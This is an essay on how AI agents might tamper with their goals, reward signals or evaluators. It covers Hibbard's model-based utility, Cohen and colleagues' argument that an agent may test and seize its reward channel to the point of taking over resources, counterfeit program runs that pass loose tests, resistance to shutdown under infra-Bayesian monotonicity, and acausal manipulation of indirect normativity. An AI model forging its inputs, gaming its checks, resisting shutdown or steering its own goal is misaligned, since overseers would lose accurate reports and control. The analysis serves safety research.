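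An AI can preserve its goal without being programmed with a separate drive to do so. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes a computer inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The computer has a model of the whole grid, including itself, and looks for the output whose consequences best satisfy a goal about the grid. It might take itself apart for materials, but its goal doesn't change, because a successor with a different goal would produce a grid that satisfies the current goal less well. One commenter pointed out that a real machine would only approximate this, and that if each successor were designed slightly worse than the last, the errors could add up to disaster after a trillion steps.

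An agent that resists correction treats its present values as settled. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend decision theory to agents uncertain about their own values, and prove that under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has positive expected utility for such an agent. An AI that regarded P as a rough draft of its real goal could therefore have a reason to welcome the authors' meeting, as long as it expected the meeting to clarify the goal rather than replace it. This is the idea behind uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent plans for updates but can't steer what it should expect to learn from them.

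### When the program is sound and the file is false

The AI could still forge D despite these results. Everitt, Filan and colleagues make the same point about their chess player, which keeps its utility function but might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. In the town's case, current-function optimisation removes the reward for overwriting P but not the 100 points for a false file.

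Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, based his remedy for the delusion box on how people form judgements. He can't see his dogs as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, because he relies on a model of the world built from what he has seen. If he watches a film that evening, it shows him false events but doesn't change his mind about the dogs.

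Hibbard's agent likewise computes its utility in two steps. It first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then considers each course z that the hidden states of the environment might have taken and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

If the town's AI estimates a 90 per cent chance that the town is at 70 and a 10 per cent chance that it is at 60, it assigns a value of 69. Forging D doesn't raise this value, because the AI's history includes the forgery. This is why Hibbard insists that the utility function depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

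Hibbard demonstrates the idea in a world of three on-off variables. They follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace what it sees with readings it chooses, which makes this a small delusion box. Its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right. He proves that the agent will leave the readings alone, because if it faked them it would miss the occasional breaks in the pattern and guess less well.

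The proof depends on that 1 per cent. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would place no extra value on honest readings. He also concedes that he gives examples, not a general proof. Because the agent has to learn its model, its designers can't specify a variable in advance. They have to describe what they mean, for example "John Smith's health", and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* restates the approach and keeps the utility a function of the entire history, since the model depends on all of it.

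Everitt and colleagues work out when this would succeed. They modify the grid so that the agent sees only four nearby squares and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view but not to the grid itself. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

An agent may hesitate to falsify a view that it also needs to find its way around. But if the town's AI has its own cameras, it can falsify everything in D and still know exactly what is going on in the town.

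One solution is to make the reward function depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent's full sequence of moves is up, then right. Such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably accomplishes the task, but it has little practical use, because anyone who knew the right steps could program them directly. It also can't prevent function tampering, because once the agent replaces the reward function, the original no longer determines the reward.

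The other solution follows Hibbard and applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs. In the modified grid, an agent that tries to add a fifth fake diamond loses all the fakes and sees clearly again. To predict what it would see then, it has to keep track of the real diamond's location, so the reward function can be applied to an accurate belief.

When reward is based on the agent's beliefs, it also depends on how the agent encodes them. One version of the agent might write "90 per cent sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might write the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A change-aware agent may therefore want to prevent changes to its predictive model, even improvements, unless somebody updates the reward function to match. A change-blind agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, as long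 as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

This solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. P reads rents and waiting times from a file, so somebody would have to write a translator that turns the AI's beliefs about the town into such a file. If the translator has a flaw, the AI might look for real conditions in the town that lead to beliefs the translator misreads. The AI's observations also have to reveal progress at least some of the time, because its beliefs can't include information that is missing from its history.

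### An agent that learns its goal from a signal

In the cases so far, the AI's designers have been able to give it P, or a function like P, to apply. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to learn its goal from a signal. They argue that the agent may conclude that its goal is the signal itself, and that no observation could refute this conclusion.

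In a thought experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box (the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model). The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so it rejects the distal model and from then on maximises what the camera sees.

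The argument doesn't depend on a badly chosen goal, since the box is right by definition. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind it:

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
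- It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Testing the two models costs it little.
- It has a wide enough range of actions that some available plan would give it secure control of its reward.
- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it's possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two make the result dangerous. An agent that wants to keep a 1 in front of its camera forever can always reduce the remaining risk a little further. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that it would want all the usable energy on Earth to secure a fortress around its camera, which would leave none for people to live on.

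In the town example, even a slight suspicion can make the experiment worthwhile. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of p = 0.01 that its reward follows the ledger and not the town. Honest work earns 70 per evaluation either way. To test its suspicion, the AI falsifies one entry to read 100 and lets the town fall to 40 for that round. If its reward follows the town, it loses 30 points once and goes back to honest work. If its reward follows the ledger, it gains 30 points in that round and in every later one. Over N evaluations, the test is worthwhile if 30pN is greater than 30(1 − p), which here means N greater than 99, so an AI that looks only five evaluations ahead would not run it.

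Cohen accepts short horizons as one way to keep an agent from interfering. He finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would take over the world, though he warns that it might spend the hour arranging to break the clock. He would also isolate the agent physically, shutting it in with the person who rewards it and ending its concern for reward before that person leaves.

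Cohen also accepts that the argument fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a planet, a computer and an evaluation of simulated games, so the program would never seriously consider the more complex one. One might try to create the same bias in other agents by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to show that they don't count. But an agent can keep the proximal model by adding "unless someone presses the button" to it. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough complications of this sort would make the agent dismiss the proximal model from the start.

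Another option is to build an agent that doesn't plan in the usual rational way. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it. Such an agent should avoid radically new actions. Cohen is less confident in using other AIs to watch for tampering, because if they also seek reward, a more capable AI could offer them maximal reward forever in return for not objecting.

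Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will choose reward over the task. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should do, and that it can interfere with those observations whether or not anyone calls them reward.

Cohen says nobody has a convincing way to turn the simplest fix, telling the AI to improve the world and not the number, into a program that selects actions accordingly, though he doesn't consider it impossible. A goal-program removes part of this difficulty, because P's text specifies exactly what to compute. But the AI must still apply P to the town and not to the file, and it learns about the town only through a file, a camera or a clerk.

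## What counts as having run the program?

An AI with an execution objective gains nothing by forging a data file, but its objective must include a way to tell whether a physical process was a run of the goal-program. The voltages in a processor change, and somebody has to decide which changes count as carrying out a given list of instructions.

P is too short to show the difficulty well. Suppose instead that the goal-program is W, a simulation of a town and the people living in it. W takes no input. At each step it computes the next state of every street, house and brain from the current one. Its designers think the lives inside are worth living, so they want W to run for as many steps as possible.

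### How a loose test rewards counterfeits

The simplest test checks only the result. If the objective counts a run whenever the right final state of W appears in memory, the AI can write that state there directly, provided it knows the state from an earlier run or can find it by some shortcut. Copying a stored state takes almost no computation and doesn't involve simulating anyone's life in the town. A stricter test might compare the state at every thousandth step with a reference, but the AI could still look for an abbreviated variant of W that reaches the same checkpoints while leaving out most of what goes on in the residents' heads.

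Encryption can lead a test to reject a genuine run or accept a false one. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it. A computer could carry out every step of W this way, but an inspector without the key would see only noise, so a test based on what inspectors recognise would reject a genuine run. It would be far worse to accept anything that some key could turn into W's history, because for any string of random bits, there is a key of the same length that turns it into any other string of that length. The AI could then claim that the jiggling atoms in a rock had run W, even though W's history would come entirely from the key.

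Suppose W needs a million operations per step, the AI can perform 10^30 operations in total, and its objective counts steps. Running W gives it 10^24 steps. A counterfeit that needs only 100,000 operations per step gives it 10^25, so the AI prefers the counterfeit if the test can't tell it from W. If the test detects the counterfeit with probability d, and none of its steps count when it is detected, the counterfeit gives 10^25 × (1 − d) counted steps on average. That is more than 10^24 whenever d is below 0.9, so the AI would still prefer it.

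Asking for only one complete run weakens the incentive but does not remove it. If the original takes ten years, the variant takes one, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an accident ends the project, the variant finishes with probability 0.99 and the original with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

Leake expected the AI to leave the program alone because long runs of variants would use up computing power for supposedly no gain. This is correct if only running W satisfies the objective. If the test is loose enough to accept variants, the AI could save computing power by running a simpler variant instead of W. The scheme therefore needs an exact criterion for having run W, and Leake's argument assumes there is one. Even then, the AI might run short stretches of variants for other reasons, such as finding out how much memory W will need. That would matter if the variants had people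 in them.

The designers can't solve this just by making the test as strict as possible. If the test required a particular pattern of voltages in a particular model of chip, W would no longer count as running once the AI moved it to better hardware.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers were arguing about what it takes to run a program long before anyone proposed running one as a goal for an AI. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. He was arguing against the view that having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton, since a rock would then have a mind too. If Putnam was right, every rock is already running W, so an AI's execution objective would be met before the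 AI did anything.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument before replying to it. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. The time from 12:00 to 12:07 can be divided into seven one-minute stages of the rock, s1 to s7. Over seven steps, an automaton that alternates between two states should go through the sequence ABABABA. If the rock counts as being in state A during s1, s3, s5 and s7, and in state B during s2, s4 and s6, it goes through that sequence. The method works for any automaton without input, however complicated, because one can always group the rock's stages to match.

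John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program. Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that a physical state is computational only relative to somebody who gives it that role, so being computational is not a physical feature like mass. W's designers could accept this and write the interpretation they want into the objective. They only have to make sure that the AI can't choose a more convenient one.

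*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* shows what is odd about Putnam's mapping by replacing the rock with a list of consecutive integers. If we match step N of a machine's run with the integer N, the list "implements" the machine just as the rock does, but the mapping only lists the steps of the computation. The post argues that not all mappings are like this, using the idea of a reduction from complexity theory, which is a way of converting one problem into another. When a real computer runs W, a short description of how memory represents the town is enough to read off each new state, whereas with the rock we have to work out W's states first and then attach them to the rock.

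### What else the machine would have done

Chalmers replies that a matching sequence is not enough. To implement an automaton, a system must have a physical state for every state in the automaton's table, and each of those physical states must reliably cause the right next one. Putnam's rock has nothing corresponding to any states the automaton didn't enter on this run, and if the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have left the sequence before 12:02. The rock matches only a trace, the record of one run. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence as he does without being a cognitive system.

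He then shows that his own requirement is too weak for automata that take no input, such as W. An object can meet it for any such automaton if it contains a clock, which reliably ticks through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states are matched to the automaton's actual run. If the automaton has a state that doesn't come up in that run, the clock's states with the dial at 2 are matched to the run that would start from there, and so on until no states are left over. Because the clock always ticks on, all the required claims about what the object would do are true. Marks on a rock can serve as the dial, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain something that can serve as the clock.

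Allowing input helps less than one might hope. For example, a machine might check whether each number it receives is prime, then print 0 either way. By the same definition, a device that always prints 0 also implements this machine, as long as it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. An AI with the goal of running the prime-checking machine could therefore meet its goal by running this device, without checking any primes.

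Chalmers solves this by looking at the structure within each state. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state consists of many parts, like the cells of a grid, and the rules specify how each part's next value depends on the present values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each part and responds correctly to every combination of values. W is naturally described as an automaton of this kind, with a part for each small piece of the town, and a clock with a dial can't implement it.

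False implementations remain possible in principle, but each part has to store the history of all the parts. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, so an AI would not save computing power that way. The bigger problem for W's designers is that Chalmers's condition may be too strict. Ordinary computers with virtual memory put data wherever there is free space, so a part of W might have no region of its own. Chalmers suggests that a weaker condition could work, but leaves open how far one can relax it before false implementations become possible again without this growth in size.

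The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a more recent proposal, Anderson and Piccinini's "robust mapping account" of 2024. It requires each physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. For example, suppose a rock warms in the sun one degree at a time, and somebody reads its successive temperatures as the states 0, 1, 0, 1 of an alternating machine. We can work out from the rock's temperature whether the machine is in its first 0 or its second, but we can't work that out from the state 0 alone. The temperature is too informative, so by this standard the rock isn't running the machine.

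Even a good account of implementation may count one machine as running several programs. In *computation implementation cognition*, Shagrir examines cases in which one physical system implements several automata at once, and finds that Chalmers's theory allows them. W's designers needn't object to this if W really is one of the automata, but an objective to "run W and nothing else" would be hard to satisfy.

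In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop objects to giving unused possibilities any role. He imagines a robot looking at a red square, whose program is supposed to give it conscious experience. Since the robot's input never changes, many branches of the program never run. Bishop deletes these branches one at a time until the robot can only go through one fixed sequence of states. If unused branches matter to experience, the robot's experience of red must change at some point, even though nothing that happens in the robot has changed. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the original program produced experience, a counting machine would too, given a suitable mapping from its states to the program's. He takes this as a reason to reject the idea that programs produce experience.

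Like Bishop's robot, a sealed goal-program receives only inputs that its designers have fixed in advance. If every component uses up some of an AI's resources, the AI has a reason to delete whatever W never uses. Chalmers's test would prevent this, but the AI would then have to maintain circuits that never do anything. Without a test like this, it's hard to explain why a counter isn't also running W.

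### Which computations does the universe run?

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory of agents whose losses depend on which computations the universe runs. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the agent tries to make it small. They mainly wanted to describe an agent in Emmy's position, which has to find itself in a world described from the outside. They also hoped to make its beliefs harder for agents in other possible universes to manipulate. But the theory also includes a test for whether the universe has run a given program, which an execution objective lacks.

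In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy informally explained the test to Filan as whether the way the physical world looks depends on the program's output. If it does, the universe runs the program. This test considers what the world would have looked like if the mathematics had come out differently, whereas Chalmers considers what a machine would have done if it had been in another state.

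The theory begins with a finite list of programs. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program on the list. In one computational universe 7×9 is 63, in another it is 42, and in a third it is 16. Only the first is right about this product, but someone who hasn't done the multiplication may be unable to rule out the others. Each computational universe also assigns outputs to programs that never finish. These outputs are fictitious but harmless, because no observation could contradict them.

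Let α be the set of all computational universes consistent with a given complete physical history. If 7×9 equals 63 in every member of α, then something in that history depended on the product. Perhaps somebody typed it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or laid out 63 tiles in a 7 by 9 grid. If α also contains universes in which the product is 42 or 16, nobody ever did any of these things. The universe can also run the computation only in part. If people had worked out only that the product is odd, α would exclude 42 and 16 but might still include 61.

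An agent can't look up α, so it has to derive α from its beliefs about physics and mathematics. These beliefs are connected. For example, the agent may not know what P will output but still believe that the number on the screen will match P's output. The *bridge transform* converts such joint beliefs into beliefs about α.

It does this by considering every possible joint belief about the true computational universe, the set α and the physical state of the world. A belief has to pass two checks. First, the true computational universe must always belong to α. Second, if we replace the true computational universe with others in any way we like and discard the cases where the replacement is outside α, the agent's original beliefs about mathematics and physics must still allow what remains. So we can change the mathematics freely within α, and the physics will still make sense.

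For example, a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp comes on with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The agent has no idea what the output is. In any case where the universe hasn't run the program, α contains both outputs, so the lamp's behaviour has to fit both. The total probability of such cases is at most 0.3 with the lamp on (the smaller of 0.8 and 0.3) and at most 0.2 with it off (the smaller of 0.2 and 0.7). The probability that the universe hasn't run the program is therefore at most 0.5. If the lamp behaved the same way for either output, this limit would be 1. If the lamp always came on when the output was 0 and never when it was 1, the limit would be 0, and the agent could be certain that the universe had run the program.

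### Why ordinary probability isn't enough

The lamp example works only because the agent has no probabilities for the program's output, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent always has them. Suppose such an agent gives each output a probability of 0.5, and the program has no effect on the lamp or anything else. We would like the agent to conclude that the universe isn't running this program.

To reach that conclusion, the agent would need a belief in which α contains both outputs. But the second check lets us replace the output with 0 in every case, which gives 0 a probability of 1. The agent's original beliefs give it only 0.5, so the check fails. Only beliefs in which the universe has run the program can pass. The same holds for any other probabilities, including certainty about the answer. An ordinary Bayesian agent would therefore believe that more or less every program is always running,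 and would regard an execution objective as already achieved.

An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and judges each plan by the distribution under which it does worst. The set lets the agent represent Knightian uncertainty, which means not knowing what probability to assign. If the agent has this uncertainty about a program that outputs 0 or 1, its set includes a distribution that makes 0 certain, one that makes 1 certain, and every distribution in between. Replacing one output with the other then turns one distribution in the set into another that is also in the set, so the agent can consistently believe that nobody has run the program.

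### The monotonicity principle

With the original bridge transform, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. As Kosoy explains in her conversation with Filan, any description of the world might be a coarse summary of a finer structure that contains more computations. Something smaller than quantum fields might, for example, encode many suffering humans. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, so a preference that the program not run can't guide the agent's choices.

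The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, is that running more programs can't raise the agent's loss.

Kosoy has illustrated this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Such an agent finds itself in the world through its own source code. The universe contains it seeing a red room if the world would look different depending on what its code decides to do when the input is a red room. Roughly, there are four possibilities, and the principle restricts their losses as follows:

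L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

The agent must therefore rank neither experience as the worst outcome and both as the best, with ties allowed. Suppose the green room is a torture chamber, and we try to give the agent a loss of 0 for red only, 5 for neither, 6 for both and 10 for green only. The agent will act as if each outcome's loss were the highest among that outcome and any outcomes that add experiences to it. Its effective losses are 6 for red only, 10 for neither, 6 for both and 10 for green only. It therefore no longer prefers seeing neither room to being tortured, and doesn't mind torture if it also sees the red room.

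Unlike most people, a monotonic agent can't consider a world so bad that it would be better if it didn't exist. If the agent cares about the whole world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and creating another, disconnected world never makes things worse. If it is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

Kosoy and Appel called this odd and suggested several responses, from saying that people aren't perfect physicalists to accepting the consequences. They also thought the damage might be limited in practice. An AI that learned a person's values and forced them into monotonic form would mostly go wrong when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. It could also go wrong if it made separate worlds for different users, because it might not count atrocities against Bob in Alice's world as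 a loss.

An AI that only has to run W satisfies the principle automatically, since running more of W is always at least as good. The principle becomes a problem when the designers also want to restrict how the AI does this. For example, they may want it to run W without simulating other people in pain, which it might do to predict somebody's behavior. A monotonic agent would give this restriction no weight.

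Ogren's *conservative bridge transform*, published in April 2025, removes the principle. It starts from the beliefs that pass the original checks, keeps only those that assume no more computation than the physics requires, and then adds back the variations needed to keep the theory consistent. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, so it can act on a preference that the program shouldn't run. The agent with the two rooms can keep the losses we first tried to give it.

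Kosoy and Appel had mentioned much the same idea in 2021 as a "cheap" way out. They were reluctant to use it because they wanted an agent's conclusions about what is running only to become more definite as it learns more, and the idea breaks this property. Suppose there are only two computational universes and one possible physical state. Using the conservative transform, an agent that knows nothing about which universe is correct concludes that nobody has run the computation that would tell them apart. If it then learns that the first one is correct, it concludes that the universe has run this computation, which it had previously ruled out. Kosoy and Appel expected a flaw of this kind to interfere with learning. When Ogren published the revision, nobody had proved any guarantees about how well physicalist agents learn, which Ogren called the biggest remaining hole in the theory.

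### Exact copies count once

The set α shows whether the universe has run a computation but not how many times. Kosoy defends this by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and they presumably remain two if somebody moves them next to each other. But a single computer may calculate every byte twice to protect against errors from cosmic rays, and another may just have thicker wires. She sees no clear point between these cases at which two copies become one.

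If an AI judged its success this way, it would gain nothing by running the first thousand years of W twice, except insurance against a fault. It would also gain nothing by rerunning P on the old data file. Designers who wanted every repeated run to count couldn't get this by numbering the copies, because if the AI knows that the numbers don't affect the result, it knows that running one copy settles the output of all of them.

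Even if copies count only once, the AI does better by running W further as long as W keeps reaching new states, so it would still have a reason to turn everything within reach into computing hardware, as Leake expects. But if W ever returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself, the repetitions would be worthless to the AI.

This is a moral position as well as a technical convenience. The AI would not count two identical happy towns as twice as good as one. It would also count no additional harm from running an exact copy of a miserable life, even with the conservative transform.

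### Which counterfeits the theory excludes

The rock's warming no longer counts as evidence that the universe has run W, because the rock would have warmed in the same way whatever W's next state was. With the original bridge transform, the AI can't be certain that the rock isn't running W at some finer level, but it doesn't count this possibility in a plan's favor. It judges its plans by the worst case, and for an AI that wants W to run, the worst case is that the rock isn't running it. The same reasoning excludes counters, lists of integers and random bits that can be decoded into W's history only with a specially chosen key.

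Stored answers are harder to exclude. If the AI guesses W's final state and writes it down, nothing in the world depends on W's actual output, so the guess doesn't count even if it is right. But if the AI works out the final state by a mathematical shortcut, what it writes depends on W's output. Under an objective that mentioned only the output, this would count as a run of W, even though nobody had lived through the years in between.

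The designers therefore have to refer to the steps. Kosoy and Appel show how to do this for cellular automata. In their construction, a stretch of the grid's history counts only if the universe has run the update rule for every cell in it, including the earlier cells that those states depend on. If W's objective had this form, the abbreviated variant would earn credit only for the steps whose results affected the machine. It would lose its tenfold advantage, provided that it had omitted nine tenths of the work rather than found a more efficient way to do all of it.

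The theory doesn't determine which steps the designers should list. If they list the updates of every neuron in the simulated brains, but something smaller than a neuron turns out to matter to the residents' lives, the AI can leave it out without penalty. The designers also have to decide how much credit to give for a partial run, in which α narrows down the result of a step without fully determining it.

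An encrypted run of W counts in full, because the encrypted bits would be different if W's states were different. Kosoy says a physicalist agent doesn't care at all how the universe implements a computation. This seems right as far as the residents are concerned. But without the key, nobody outside could check that the AI was running W, so people would have to rely on the AI's objective being correct from the start.

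The test also depends on what the AI believes. If it is wrong about how its hardware works, it may be convinced that a faulty machine is running W. In a sense this is an ordinary mistake, which the AI would want to discover because its loss depends on what the universe runs, not on what the AI believes. It is less clear that there is always a fact about what the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel point out that if an agent's initial beliefs include a mathematical fact, the bridge transform treats the universe as having computed it. They suggest that this may still be objective, because the agent is part of the universe and contains the fact. They had not proved that two physicalist agents would agree about which computations are running, and left the question for future work.

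One sceptic accepted that the theory gives consistent answers but didn't see how to get to it from ordinary, confused intuitions about when a physical process carries out a computation. Kosoy replied that she judges such a theory by whether it is elegant, meets reasonable requirements and fits with other theories she trusts. Designers could use her test without settling that dispute, since they can put any precise criterion into an objective. But they chose W for the sake of the people in it. If the test is wrong about what it takes for those people to exist, the AI could satisfy it perfectly with nobody living in the town.

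## Is a program that takes no input out of the AI's reach?

Designers can avoid deciding what counts as a run by defining the AI's goal in terms of what a program would return, whether or not any machine ever runs it. For example, the sealed version of P has the town's data file written into its text and returns 62. An AI can overwrite the disk that holds it, but the original text would still return 62, just as 7×9 would still be 63 if every calculator broke.

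### The result and the machine that displays it

An output objective for this sealed version of P would be useless. P would return 62 whatever the AI did, so the AI would have no reason to tamper with it or to do anything else. To be useful, a sealed program has to return something the AI can act on, such as a rule for judging towns. Let R be a program that takes no input and simulates a group of researchers, who discuss what makes a town good and then write down a rule. The AI's goal is to make the real town do well by the rule that R returns. This is a form of indirect normativity.

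The AI may not know what R returns. If a machine runs R and prints the rule, the printout is only evidence of what R returns. Suppose the AI thinks the rule is equally likely to put clinics first or clean air first, and it has time for only one project. The town scores 70 under the rule with the right project and 50 with the wrong one, so a blind choice scores 60 on average. An accurate printout raises this to 70. If the AI rigs the machine to print "clinics", the average falls back to 60, because the printout no longer gives it any information about the rule. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the machine working correctly, whereas an AI whose goal was to satisfy whatever rule the machine printed would rig it to print the rule that is easiest to satisfy.

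This removes the incentive to falsify R's result on the disk, in the processor or on the screen. It doesn't protect the AI's information about the town, which has to come from outside R. The AI's record of its goal is also a physical object that could be replaced, but an AI that judges the future by its present goal gains nothing by replacing it.

### Christiano's definition of 2012

Christiano published his formal version of indirect normativity on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012, and then presented it on the forum LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012). The definition combines a person, H, with a computer, T, to produce a number, U.

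H is a mathematical description of one particular person. The definition begins with neuroimaging data from that person's brain and specifies a brute-force search for a model that explains the data. The definition picks out H even if nobody carries out the search, just as "the largest prime below 10^(10^100)" picks out a number that nobody could ever calculate. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described how a search for the simplest matching program might find something other than the person.

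T is an idealised computer with no limits on memory or running time. Christiano only needed to specify its input-output behaviour, and he thought the definition of a Turing machine, or of Python with unlimited memory, would be enough. H works at a terminal connected to T and eventually returns U, which the AI tries to maximise.

One reader compared this to kidnapping somebody and shutting them in a box for life to answer a moral question, and warned that the prisoner might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H, with unlimited computing power, would probably start by creating an extremely pleasant place to work, then find company by running copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The reader still worried that H's early choices about this environment could change H's character and so affect every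 later choice.

H might also accidentally start a program that never finishes, which would hang the terminal, with catastrophic consequences. T could stop anything that runs for more than, say, a million years, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations eventually, which no fixed limit would allow. A commenter suggested giving T an extra instruction that checks whether a program will ever halt. This would solve the problem for H but make U somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

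Christiano did not think his definition adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and he told LessWrong readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He thought the definition's advantage was its precision, which let people state their objections concretely. He also saw some virtue in delegation, because people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to somebody with more time.

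### How an AI could raise a fixed number

U is even better insulated than R's rule. Unlike an ordinary utility function, which takes a description of the world as input, U takes no input. It is a long calculation with one answer, so it isn't obvious how an AI could make that answer higher.

Christiano explained that the people inside the calculation can do whatever they like before they return the number, including simulating the AI. They might simulate worlds like Earth, find the AI in one of them, and return 1 if it treats people well and 0.2 if it doesn't. U is still a fixed number, but its value depends on how an AI of this design decides.

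This is acausal influence, in which a decision affects a result because the result depends on a prediction or copy of the decision. Suppose a baker knows a customer so well that on Monday night she bakes whatever he will choose on Tuesday. His choice sends no signal back to Monday, but she bakes rye because he is going to choose rye. Updateless decision theory, which Christiano had in mind for the AI, takes such connections into account. An agent that follows it evaluates what would be true if its decision procedure gave one answer or another, both in the agent itself and wherever somebody simulates the procedure.

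An AI that counts only physical effects would see no way to change U, so it would have no reason to prefer one action over another. Christiano's definition therefore requires an AI that also counts effects through predictions. R doesn't require this, because it returns a rule about the real town, and an AI can improve the town by physical means.

### The reverse AI box problem

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* warned that if the AI can influence the calculation acausally, it might induce the simulated person to return a definition that is easy to maximise. After further thought, the commenter called this a "pretty strong argument" against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the person is supposed to return.

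Another commenter replied that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. An AI box is a sealed computer that keeps a dangerous AI from influencing people outside it. Here the people are inside the sealed program and the AI is outside, so the commenter called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", in which the program must not "let the AGI in" (artificial general intelligence). The program should take no input and return its result blindly. It also shouldn't run a copy of the outside AI, but this isn't a new requirement, since it shouldn't run any hostile AI. The first commenter accepted the point about copies.

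Christiano answered that once the people inside are powerful enough, they do let the AGI in, "because this is how you control it". The second commenter objected that the AI is supposed to influence how well its goal is achieved, but must not influence the researchers who are still writing the goal. According to the interpretation in a further comment, Christiano was treating this separation as a precaution that the researchers might drop once they understood enough theory to model the AI safely.

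The second commenter's reply seems right if the researchers never think about the AI, but giving the program no input can't stop them from doing so. They are choosing the AI's goal and want to foresee its behaviour, and they have a computer that can simulate anything. They might not even need a full simulation, because a general argument about how such an AI would respond is already a prediction of its choice.

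### Two goals

Suppose R's researchers have to choose between two goals. Goal A is to keep the town's streetlights working, which the AI can do perfectly, for a satisfaction of 1. Goal B is to make the residents' lives good, for which the AI can reach a satisfaction of only 0.6. The researchers care about the residents, so they value an AI that pursues B at 0.6, one that pursues A at 0.1, and one that does nothing at 0.

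The AI might be cooperative and pursue whichever goal R returns. Or it might be stubborn, pursuing A if R returns A but doing nothing if R returns B. The outcome depends on what the researchers predict and which effects the AI counts:

| | Researchers who don't predict the AI | Researchers who predict the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI counts only physical effects | R returns B; AI achieves 0.6 | R returns B; AI achieves 0.6 |
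| AI also counts effects through predictions | R returns B; AI achieves 0.6 | R returns A; AI achieves 1 |

An AI that counts only physical effects treats R's answer as settled, even if it doesn't know the answer. Let p be the probability it assigns to R returning A. Cooperation is worth p + 0.6(1 − p), and stubbornness is worth p. The AI therefore cooperates unless it is certain of A, and researchers who foresee this will return B.

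If the AI also counts the effects it has through predictions of its behavior, its choice depends on whether the researchers predict it. If they don't, they return B regardless, so the AI would get nothing by being stubborn, and it cooperates. If they do, they would return B for a cooperative AI but A for a stubborn one, since A would then score 0.1 and B 0. The AI then gets 1 instead of 0.6 by being stubborn, without sending any message or touching any machine.

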